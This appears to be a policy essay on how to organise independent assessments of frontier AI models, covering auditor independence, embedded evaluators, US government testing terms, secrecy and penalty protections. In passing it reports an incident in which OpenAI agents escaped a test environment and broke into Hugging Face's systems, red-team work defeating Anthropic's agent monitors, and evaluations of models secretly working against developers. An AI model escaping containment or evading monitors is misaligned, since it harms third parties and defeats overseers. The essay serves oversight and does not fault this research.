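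The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, presents outside assessment as a complement to the work of internal teams, for use where appropriate. That is a fair description of voluntary practice, but in a trial the organiser has to decide which models need outside assessment, because a company might leave out its riskiest one.

The UK's net zero building pilot had a good way of limiting participants' influence over thresholds, because owners could object to a limit but could not change the national carbon budget behind it. Frontier AI has no equivalent to this budget, so an agency would have to state in advance how much risk it would accept.

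### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on choosing and paying assessors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

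This system already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, an audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed an inaccurate report could lose its certification.

The safeguards did not work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

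The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
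- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. For particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the re-checks were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the re-checks. Auditors seem to have been inventing numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

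Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Plants under the new system also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from accurate reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

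Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants it audited under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The new system did not end false reporting. For particulates, 39 per cent of auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of re-checks. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped.

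They argue that the changes depended on one another. If factories had still chosen their auditors, auditors known for leniency would have won business despite the re-checks. Without re-checks, a factory could have bribed its auditor on top of the fixed fee. A randomly assigned auditor would still have skipped samples if the fee had not covered the cost of taking them.

### What AI evaluation could borrow from Gujarat

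Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a shared fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing its founding members together and providing the first money. An assessor would then depend less on any one company. But if the Forum also decided who received the money, assessors would depend on the companies as a group, and competing companies may well all dislike a strict assessor. The organiser could avoid this by collecting a fee from every participant and running the fund itself. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests that no evaluator should rely on a single funder and that companies should hold no seats on an evaluator's board.

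Assigning assessors at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where more auditors were interested than the experiment needed and the method for measuring soot was standard. Few organisations can examine whether a model conceals its intentions, and an expert in that may know little about biological weapons. The organiser could approve three or four assessors for each subject and draw lots among them. A company could object to an assessor for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest, but it couldn't choose the replacement.

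Re-checks would work for tests that a second team can repeat. If each result has a one-in-five chance of being re-checked, an assessor who falsifies five results has about a 67% chance of having at least one re-checked (1 − 0.8⁵). The company would have to keep the tested version of the model available, and the organiser would need to know how much scores normally vary before accusing anyone of dishonesty.

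Paying assessors for accuracy would transfer least well to AI. The colleges in Gujarat could measure a pollutant's concentration again, but a second assessment can't settle whether a company's safety team has enough authority. Assessors who were paid more for agreeing with a second team would have a reason to give the conventional answer.

Gujarat's auditors made up readings, whereas an AI assessor who wants to stay on good terms with a company is more likely to accept a narrow scope or soften a conclusion, which re-checking numbers would not reveal. Companies in a voluntary trial also face no penalty like losing their electricity, so honest reports may do less to change their behaviour than they did in Gujarat.

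### Who is independent enough to assess a frontier model

*Frontier AI Auditing* bases its proposed independence rules for AI largely on financial auditing. Its authors include staff of METR and other organisations that assess models, so they know the difficulties firsthand, though some would benefit from more demand for audits.

Under these rules, the person leading an audit would hold no shares directly in the company, and everyone else involved would disclose any they held. Audit firms would keep their auditing separate from any consulting. People moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before working for the other side. Auditors would also choose their own measures and criteria instead of just checking those the company had selected.

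An audit firm should also not depend too heavily on one client. In other fields, a single client can typically provide no more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. If an AI auditor earned all its fees from frontier developers in equal shares, it would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 per cent, and there may not be many more developers than that. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also work for other kinds of company.

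#### Fees, free access and AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum recommends the AEF-1 standard as a baseline for agreements between developers and assessors. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, it is the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It requires assessors to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company, and prohibits payment that depends on the findings.

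These are sensible minimum terms, but disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and an assessor on a flat fee may still worry that a harsh report will lose it the next contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay assessors that don't make them directly dependent on the company.

Fear of losing access to a company's models could influence an assessor that takes no payment, just as fear of losing a contract could influence a paid one. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but according to its *Featured Research* page, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. An assessor that loses this access cannot do its work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing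 access or facing legal threats.

#### Experts who own shares

Many people with the expertise to audit frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. An expert with $2 million in a developer's shares would lose $100,000 by publishing a damaging report that lowered the share price by 5 per cent. That loss could easily be more than the fee for the audit.

Excluding everyone with shares might leave too few auditors. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, so many future experts will probably own shares too. Former employees may be unable to sell quickly if the company is private. Some auditors will also own a small part of an AI company through an index fund without having chosen to.

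As a compromise, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question, under a lead auditor who holds no shares. The paper concedes that the lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. It suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. An organiser could also ask the subcontractor to set out the technical evidence and let people with no stake in the outcome judge how serious it is.

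### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outside assessors mostly tested frontier models over the internet. In an embedded assessment, they get roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first one, in March 2026. A single METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

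The second followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit became six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They also could not run the model involved, as Charnock and colleagues note.

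OpenAI redacted confidential information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that, when deciding what to write and redact, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. A company can therefore influence a report without a formal veto, because the assessors want it to invite them or other outsiders again.

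Assessors who rely on a company's invitation and are on friendly terms with it can still be critical. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that automated research by the company's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic had given METR confidential material for the review. Two reviews from one assessor are too few to establish how often others hold back.

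#### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators employee-like access too. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control by the company.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. Both companies had a legitimate worry that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a competitor. But the same technical detail can be both a trade secret and the evidence for a safety finding.

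Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. The partnership may well produce good technical work, but a critical report from Faculty could put Accenture's wider business with Anthropic at risk, as well as Faculty's own fee.

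METR got different terms in October. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools, and gave up the right to block their reports. It can ask them to remove only narrow types of information, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

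These terms do not extend to all of Anthropic's assessors, which fall into three levels. METR is the only one at the highest level. Those at the middle level can publish without approval, while those at the lowest, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports by firms it had not worked with before. Readers therefore need to know an assessor's level to judge how much to infer from a favourable report or from the lack of any report.

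Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators place inspectors inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and that large banks have whole teams of examiners. Suzu Labs works in a related business, but Krell's point about staffing is hard to dispute. Bank inspectors also answer to a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic chose METR and invited it in.

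#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

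The rules on editing Apollo's reports protect its findings fairly well. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The rule for interviews is stricter, and Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

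OpenAI kept more control over scope. METR sets its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce will not be able to publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because assessors can't read the company's internal messages, can speak only to certain people, and have no remit to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI made similar criticisms. They may have a grievance, but they had also been closely involved with the METR investigation.

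Both companies gave up some control over editing between the summer and November. They still choose the assessors, and the scope still needs their agreement, so a regulator can't assume the findings cover the risks it cares about most. Charnock and colleagues recommend going further, with continuous assessments, a detailed public report at least every three months, and access to whatever assessors request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing.

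#### Auditors under the White House Accord

The White House Accord commits its signatories to hiring an external auditor by the end of December 2026. Reuters notes that the one-page document does not explain how the reviews should work. A company can therefore choose and pay its auditor, agree on a narrow scope and negotiate what is published without breaking the accord. These terms would permit a superficial audit as well as an excellent one. OpenAI has presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and thezvi finds that plausible.

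Binding laws do not necessarily separate the roles any better. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have independent audits from 2028, but each developer must hire its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Connecticut's pilot comes closer to a sound division of roles. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the state sets the risk standards and can select up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against them.

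### Evidence without a vote

Companies can reply that this separation is unrealistic because only they have the expertise and access to design a good test. There is much truth in this. Hatheway notes that nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that most of the people able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies building them. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up the software that lets the model use tools, and a version of the model without the usual safeguards. An assessor without these could easily have underestimated the model.

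The argument about access is weaker than the one about expertise, because a company that withholds access creates the problem itself. If outsiders can't test a model properly with the access they have, the organiser should ask for better access before concluding that the company has to run the test. The March assessment at Anthropic is encouraging because one outsider with good access found faults that the company had missed. But the Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Outside assessors will need more staff, and help from the company's engineers, before they can assess a whole developer.

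Expertise in building models is also different from expertise in deciding how much risk the public should bear. In May, the US government was considering a working group of industry executives and officials to develop ways of vetting new models. Hatheway argued that a group designed with the companies under review would not be independent enough. Executives would have known better than most officials which procedures were practical, but they could have advised the group without joining it.

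If companies can vote on a threshold rather than only give evidence, they can raise it even when they are in a minority and have told the panel nothing new. Suppose an agency wants to limit how often a model may help with requests for dangerous cyberattacks. Five outside experts propose limits of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent, and the agency takes the middle figure, 3 per cent. If four company representatives join the panel and each proposes 8 per cent, the middle figure rises to 5 per cent.

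If the companies could only submit evidence, they would have to give reasons. One might show that the test wrongly counts one harmless answer in a hundred as help with an attack. The experts could check this and either correct the test or raise the limit from 3 to 4 per cent. The company would still have influenced the result, and the public could see why the test or the limit had changed.

This works only if the agency can check the evidence. An agency without technical staff may have to accept whatever companies tell it, which would give them as much power as a vote. The agency should hire a few people who can reproduce a company's claims, invite outside researchers to respond, and publish the evidence with its reasons for accepting or rejecting it. Where a trade secret prevents publication, an outside expert could examine the material in confidence.

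Companies may offer less help if they have no vote. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a remedy from financial auditing, where auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without adequate justification. If a developer claimed that a test exaggerated its model's abilities but would not share the data, the assessor would keep the original score and tell readers about the refusal.

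## Setting the terms of access, secrecy and reward

The trial agreement determines whether an assessor can tell readers that a company refused to share data. It also has to specify which version of the model the assessor tests, how long the work may take, who sees the results, whether a regulator can use a bad result to penalise the company, and what the company gets for taking part. A binding law would set most of these terms for every company, but in a voluntary trial each company can negotiate them.

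### US government testing since 2024

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the government's measurement agency, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

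By May 2026 the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five major American developers now gave the government early access. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Its announcement does not list the evaluations or give results, so outsiders can't tell how many were thorough and how many were quick tests of a single ability.

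The White House order of 2 June 2026, Executive Order 14409, created a separate process for assessing AI models' hacking abilities. It told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that specialises in communications and computer networks, decides which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days. The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. NIST is only consulted.

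*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework for this testing by its deadline at the start of August. The White House did not publish the text, so the order is the best public guide to the terms.

| Term | Agreements of August 2024 | Agreements of May 2026 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models tested** | Major new models | New models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Models above a secret threshold for hacking ability |
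| **Time** | Before and after release, with no announced limit | Before and after release, with no announced limit | Up to 30 days before release to "trusted partners" |
| **Who sees the results** | The company, which gets feedback prepared with the British institute | Officials from across government may take part in the testing | Developers and researchers, "as appropriate" |
| **Publication** | No provision for public transparency | None announced | None required |
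| **Protection from penalties** | None announced | None announced | None |
| **What the company gets** | Suggestions for improving safety | Shared information and help in improving products | A say in which partners get early access |

In the latest federal step, officials met the signatories of the White House's AI accord on 3 December, CNA reports. Besides hiring auditors, the companies agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. A project director at the nonprofit Upturn had already asked what role was left for government testing if companies were setting up their own evaluations and hiring outside firms.

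### The version of the model and its safeguards

Customers normally use a model with safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and separate filters that block them. An agreement can give the assessor this version, one without the safeguards, or both.

The customer's version shows what an ordinary user could do, while the version without safeguards shows what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its refusals. Suppose the customer's version completes 2 of 50 hacking tasks and the version without safeguards completes 20. An assessor who saw only the first result might call the model harmless, and one who saw only the second would overlook the 18 tasks that the safeguards prevented. With both results, the regulator learns what the model can do and how much depends on the safeguards working.

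Companies already accept this in principle, since NIST says developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. Their main worry is theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress on the order, warns that federal systems could become a target if they collect sensitive model details and threat data.

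The company could instead keep the model on its own servers and let the assessor connect remotely. This makes the model no easier to steal, but the company may be able to record the assessor's questions and train the next model on them. CAISI's May agreements allow testing in classified facilities. This can hide the questions from the company, but it makes the government responsible for guarding the model and may leave the company's engineers unable to help when something doesn't work. A sensible compromise is to run routine tests on the company's servers and reserve the government's facilities for the few tests that must be secret.

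The agreement also has to cover changes made after the test, because developers often adjust a model until shortly before its release. The company should keep the tested version available for re-checks, report any later changes to the model or its safeguards, and allow a short retest if a change could affect the result. The 2024 and 2026 agreements cover models after release, so CAISI could at least compare the tested and released versions, but the order mentions access only before release.

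#### Who decides which models to submit

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered, but isn't required to. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the government's vetting would focus on top-tier products from American developers and exempt cheaper AI software.

Testing only the most capable models makes good use of a small staff and reduces the burden on smaller companies. But a model's price is a poor guide to its hacking ability, and the Congressional Research Service points out that narrow criteria or a major developer's refusal to take part could leave gaps. An agreement could require a short automated test of every new model and a full evaluation only of those that do well on it.

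### How long the assessor has

An early draft of the order asked for access up to 90 days before public release. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives said this would slow down their products, and the final order reduced the maximum to 30 days. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President Vance called the change a minor win for the technology industry.

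The change may be smaller than it looks, because the draft counted back from public release, while the signed order counts back from release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. If those partners have the model for three weeks before the public does, the government could see it 51 days before public release. The order doesn't specify how to count the days if a company has no partner stage.

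"Up to 30 days" also sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company could hand over a model on Friday, release it to partners on Monday and still comply with the order.

The companies' objection to a long review is reasonable, but the cost depends on how much of the review overlaps with launch preparation. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day and the company needs 25 days to prepare the launch. A 30-day review that starts at the same time as the preparation delays the launch by 5 days and costs $25 million in lost sales. A 90-day review delays it by 65 days and costs $325 million. A competitor that stayed out of the trial would avoid this loss.

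Thirty days is still tight for the assessor. If it takes five days to get the model running, fifteen to test it and four to check and write up the results, six days are left. That may be enough for the company to improve a filter and for the assessor to confirm that it works, but it probably isn't enough to retrain the model. Agents are especially slow to assess because someone has to check every step, not only whether the agent completed the task. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that an evaluation which looks only at whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way.

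An agreement could balance these interests by guaranteeing the assessor 20 days, starting when its access works. It could add ten more days only if the assessor reports a serious fault of a type listed in the agreement. The company could then plan its launch, and the assessor couldn't extend the review just because it was running late.

More testing days help little without enough staff to use them. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By November, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent leader. If three developers submitted models in the same week, the center might have to choose between shallow tests of all three and a thorough test of one.

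### Who sees the results

The company needs to know what the assessor found so it can fix the problems, but with a full list of the tests it failed, it would also know what to train for next time. The assessor could describe each type of weakness with one or two examples and withhold the other tests. If the company then corrects only the examples, the assessor will be able to detect this with the withheld tests.

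Other government agencies also have good reason to see the results. If a model can break into a widely used hospital system, the officials who help hospitals defend themselves need to know quickly. CAISI's agreements allow evaluators from across government to take part, and a group of experts from several agencies gives it regular feedback. But each extra reader makes a leak more likely and may use the information for other purposes. Semafor suggests that the real value of the White House framework is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, including for use in offensive cyber operations. A company might be willing to help the government find weaknesses in its model but object to helping it plan attacks.

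The order allows for rules on how the government may use the models. A trial agreement should specify whether evaluation is the only permitted use, name the agencies that will receive results, and require each agency to accept the same terms.

Legislators need to see the results to decide on a binding requirement. Sending them the results directly would also make it harder for anyone in government to suppress an awkward finding. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that findings could be altered or toned down to suit the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more prominence and money. If the agreement required each report to go to the company, the agency's head and a congressional committee on the same day, the centre could benefit from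 White House support without depending on the White House to pass on its findings.

### The dispute over secrecy

The order classifies only the benchmarking process. The framework for cooperation between companies and the government is neither classified nor public, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which the framework might cover, reviewed a draft, so they know more about it than the public does. When the White House announced that it had finished the framework, it did not say when companies would start using it, as Wang (2026) notes in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

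Participation can also be secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman said so, calling the process "productive". A company can therefore stay away without harming its reputation.

CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press says Congress began asking in August why the centre no longer released its reports on how safely AI systems were performing.

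#### The case for hidden tests

The best argument for secrecy is that companies can train for a test they have seen. In a test of dangerous abilities, a company close to the threshold benefits from a low score. Suppose a model can complete 30 of 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 25. If the company learns ten of those 30 tasks, it can train the model to refuse them, and the score falls to 20 even though the model can still carry out similar attacks.

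Keeping the threshold secret is also easier to justify for AI evaluations than for bicycle helmets. A helmet designed to keep peak acceleration just below the 300 g limit still has to absorb the impact, whereas an AI company that aims just below a threshold may only have taught its model to do badly on the test.

Security is another good reason for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model broke into a computer system could help criminals do the same, with or without that model. Companies will also share less about how their models work if they think competitors will read it.

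#### The case for publication

The main purpose of a trial is to find faults in the test, and outsiders can't do that if they know nothing about it. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits. In those fields the government uses some combination of published criteria, public consultation, and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review.

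Semafor accepts that nobody would trust secret methods of approving medicines or testing cars. But it argues that people shouldn't conclude the government is hiding something important, because the science of AI safety is so young that there isn't much to hide yet. It compares AI today with aviation in the 1920s. This may well describe the testing accurately, but it is a poor argument for keeping the framework secret, because if the methods are immature, officials need more outside criticism.

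The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked the White House in a letter to release the framework. By early September, the dispute had also reached the courts. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports a lawsuit against federal agencies amid allegations that the framework could hide corruption and the manipulation of AI. The allegations are unproven, but the government can't easily rebut them while it keeps the text secret, even if the framework is harmless.

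#### What to publish and when

Treating different kinds of information separately in the agreement would resolve most of the dispute. Test questions that the assessor will reuse should stay secret, as should the details of any attack that still works. The government could publish its standard agreement, the risks it tests for, the type of test and the role of each agency without helping anyone cheat on the tests or carry out an attack. It could also name the companies and models in the trial, and report whether the assessors had the access they asked for.

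Some information should also be kept secret only temporarily. The organiser could replace a quarter of its test questions each year and publish the old ones with the results, so that researchers could check them for errors. The pass mark can stay secret during a short trial, but a company can't be expected to obey a law without being told the pass mark.

The UK AI Security Institute also relies on companies to grant it access voluntarily. Its 2025 testing with CAISI, its American counterpart, shows how to publish a security finding safely. NIST (2025) reports that the two institutes worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to identify security problems in the companies' systems. The companies then published posts describing the improvements they had made. Other developers could learn from these posts without attackers getting a list of unfixed flaws. But the companies could choose what to include.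 The institutes could publish their own short summary on the same day, stating how many serious problems they had found and how many remained.

The British institute's main advantage in this work may be its larger budget rather than any greater power over companies. A better-funded institute can afford to write reports for the public as well as for the company. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has publicly asked US policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may simply want competent government testing, but it also has an interest in being on good terms with the testers.

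### One agency as standard-setter and judge

If the tests have to be secret, it matters more who is allowed to check them. The NSA helps to set the threshold, and its director decides whether a model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that combining these roles leaves no outside body with the technical expertise to catch errors. If the NSA wrongly cleared a dangerous model, the government would not ask for early access to it. If the NSA wrongly decided that a model had crossed the threshold, the company could lose a month.

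The order requires the NSA director to consult the National Cyber Director and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, among others. But consultation is a weak check if those officials have no separate test results to compare with the NSA's.

As a remedy, the Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, do research for the government under long-term contracts. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already work for the department.

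These centres are not fully independent of the NSA. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which funds them, so a centre may be reluctant to say that the NSA got something wrong. The reform would still be useful if the centre had to record its own finding before seeing the NSA's. If the two findings differed, the NSA director would have to explain the final decision in writing. A congressional committee with the right security clearances could then read both.

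This would make mistakes easier to catch, but the public would still have to trust people it couldn't question. The government would need to publish at least how many models it had tested and how often the assessors disagreed.

### What participants receive

A company taking part gives up staff time and perhaps some sales, so it will want something in return. Technical feedback is the safest reward, because it helps make the model safer and is most useful to a company with faults to fix. The Congressional Research Service also mentions closer cooperation on security with defence and civilian agencies. In exchange, companies may face more probing questions about their training data, model design and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

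Publicity costs the government nothing, but companies can easily misuse it. A company could truthfully say that federal experts had examined its model, and many customers would assume the model had passed. If the results weren't published, nobody could correct them. An agreement could allow companies to say something like "We submitted this model to the trial. Taking part does not mean the government has approved it." They could quote a result only if the full summary was public.

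#### Early access for trusted partners

The order offers a more unusual benefit by letting developers work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access to covered models. A bank or an electricity company could use early access to find and repair weaknesses in its systems before criminals had a similar tool. The developer can therefore offer its customers something valuable.

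The order gives no criteria for choosing partners. A developer could favour its biggest customers, and officials could favour politically connected companies, whether or not their systems most need protection. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST consult the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria based on the functions a partner performs. A small hospital could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant would know on what grounds to challenge the decision.

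#### Credit towards a later rule

An organiser could also promise that a model which passes in the trial will count as having passed under a later law. This would appeal to companies because it would save them from repeating the work. But it would commit the regulator to accepting a result before knowing whether the test was any good. Companies also replace frontier models so quickly that the pass might apply to a model nobody uses any more. It would be safer to let companies reuse their documents and their assessors' security checks, which are probably a large part of the work and don't depend on the score.

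Excusing participants from the later rule entirely would be a mistake, since the companies most worried about the rule would join the trial to escape it. Some fear of a later rule will remain whatever the organiser offers. BGR reports general fears that the voluntary system will become mandatory, even though the order excludes licensing. That exclusion limits only how officials may read that part of the order, and Congress could still require licences by law.

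### Whether bad results can lead to penalties

Nothing in the order prevents the government from using what it learns in testing against the company. The order also says that it creates no rights enforceable in court. A company that wants protection would therefore have to get it from a separate agreement or a statute.

Companies have some reason to worry about how the government will use their test results. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. It does not say that voluntary testing led to the suspension, but companies may still wonder what a high score would lead to. In October President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. Hindustan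 Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its leaders. The commission can take companies to court for deceiving consumers, so companies will want to know whether it can see their test results.

Protection from penalties encourages companies to disclose evidence because hiding a fault can otherwise be much cheaper than admitting it. Suppose a company knows of a fault that would cost $8 million to repair, and a regulator could fine it $50 million. If the company reports the fault, it pays $58 million. If it says nothing and has a 10 per cent chance of being found out, its expected cost is $5.8 million, so a company that cared only about money would keep quiet.

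If the agreement removes the fine for faults that a company reports, reporting costs $8 million. That is far less than before but still more than the $5.8 million expected cost of hiding the fault, so the protection works only if hiding it also becomes more expensive. If the assessor's access to internal records raises the chance of discovery to 20 per cent, the expected cost of hiding the fault rises to $11.6 million, and reporting becomes cheaper. Protection and good access are therefore more effective together.

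Real companies also care about safety and their reputations, and some would report the fault anyway. Engineers may want to report it when the company's lawyers don't, and a promise of protection gives them a better argument.

Protecting companies from all consequences of the faults they disclose goes too far. A company might have known for a year that its agents could escape from a test environment and done nothing about it. If it could join a trial, disclose the fault on the first day and avoid all consequences, the trial would reward it for waiting. People harmed by the fault would also have good reason to object. At the other extreme, a regulator that kept all its usual powers could punish more of the faults it learned about, but it would probably learn about fewer.

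#### Sample terms

The following terms try to protect honest disclosure without protecting a company that hides a danger. The time limits are illustrative.

- **Existing faults.** Before testing starts, the company gives the assessor a written list of the serious faults it knows about. A fault counts as known if anyone responsible for safety has received a written report of it.
- **New faults.** The company reports any serious fault it discovers during the trial within seven days.
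- **Protection.** The agency will not seek a fine for a fault that the company has listed or reported on time, and will not use the company's report as evidence against it. This does not cover harm that occurred before the report.
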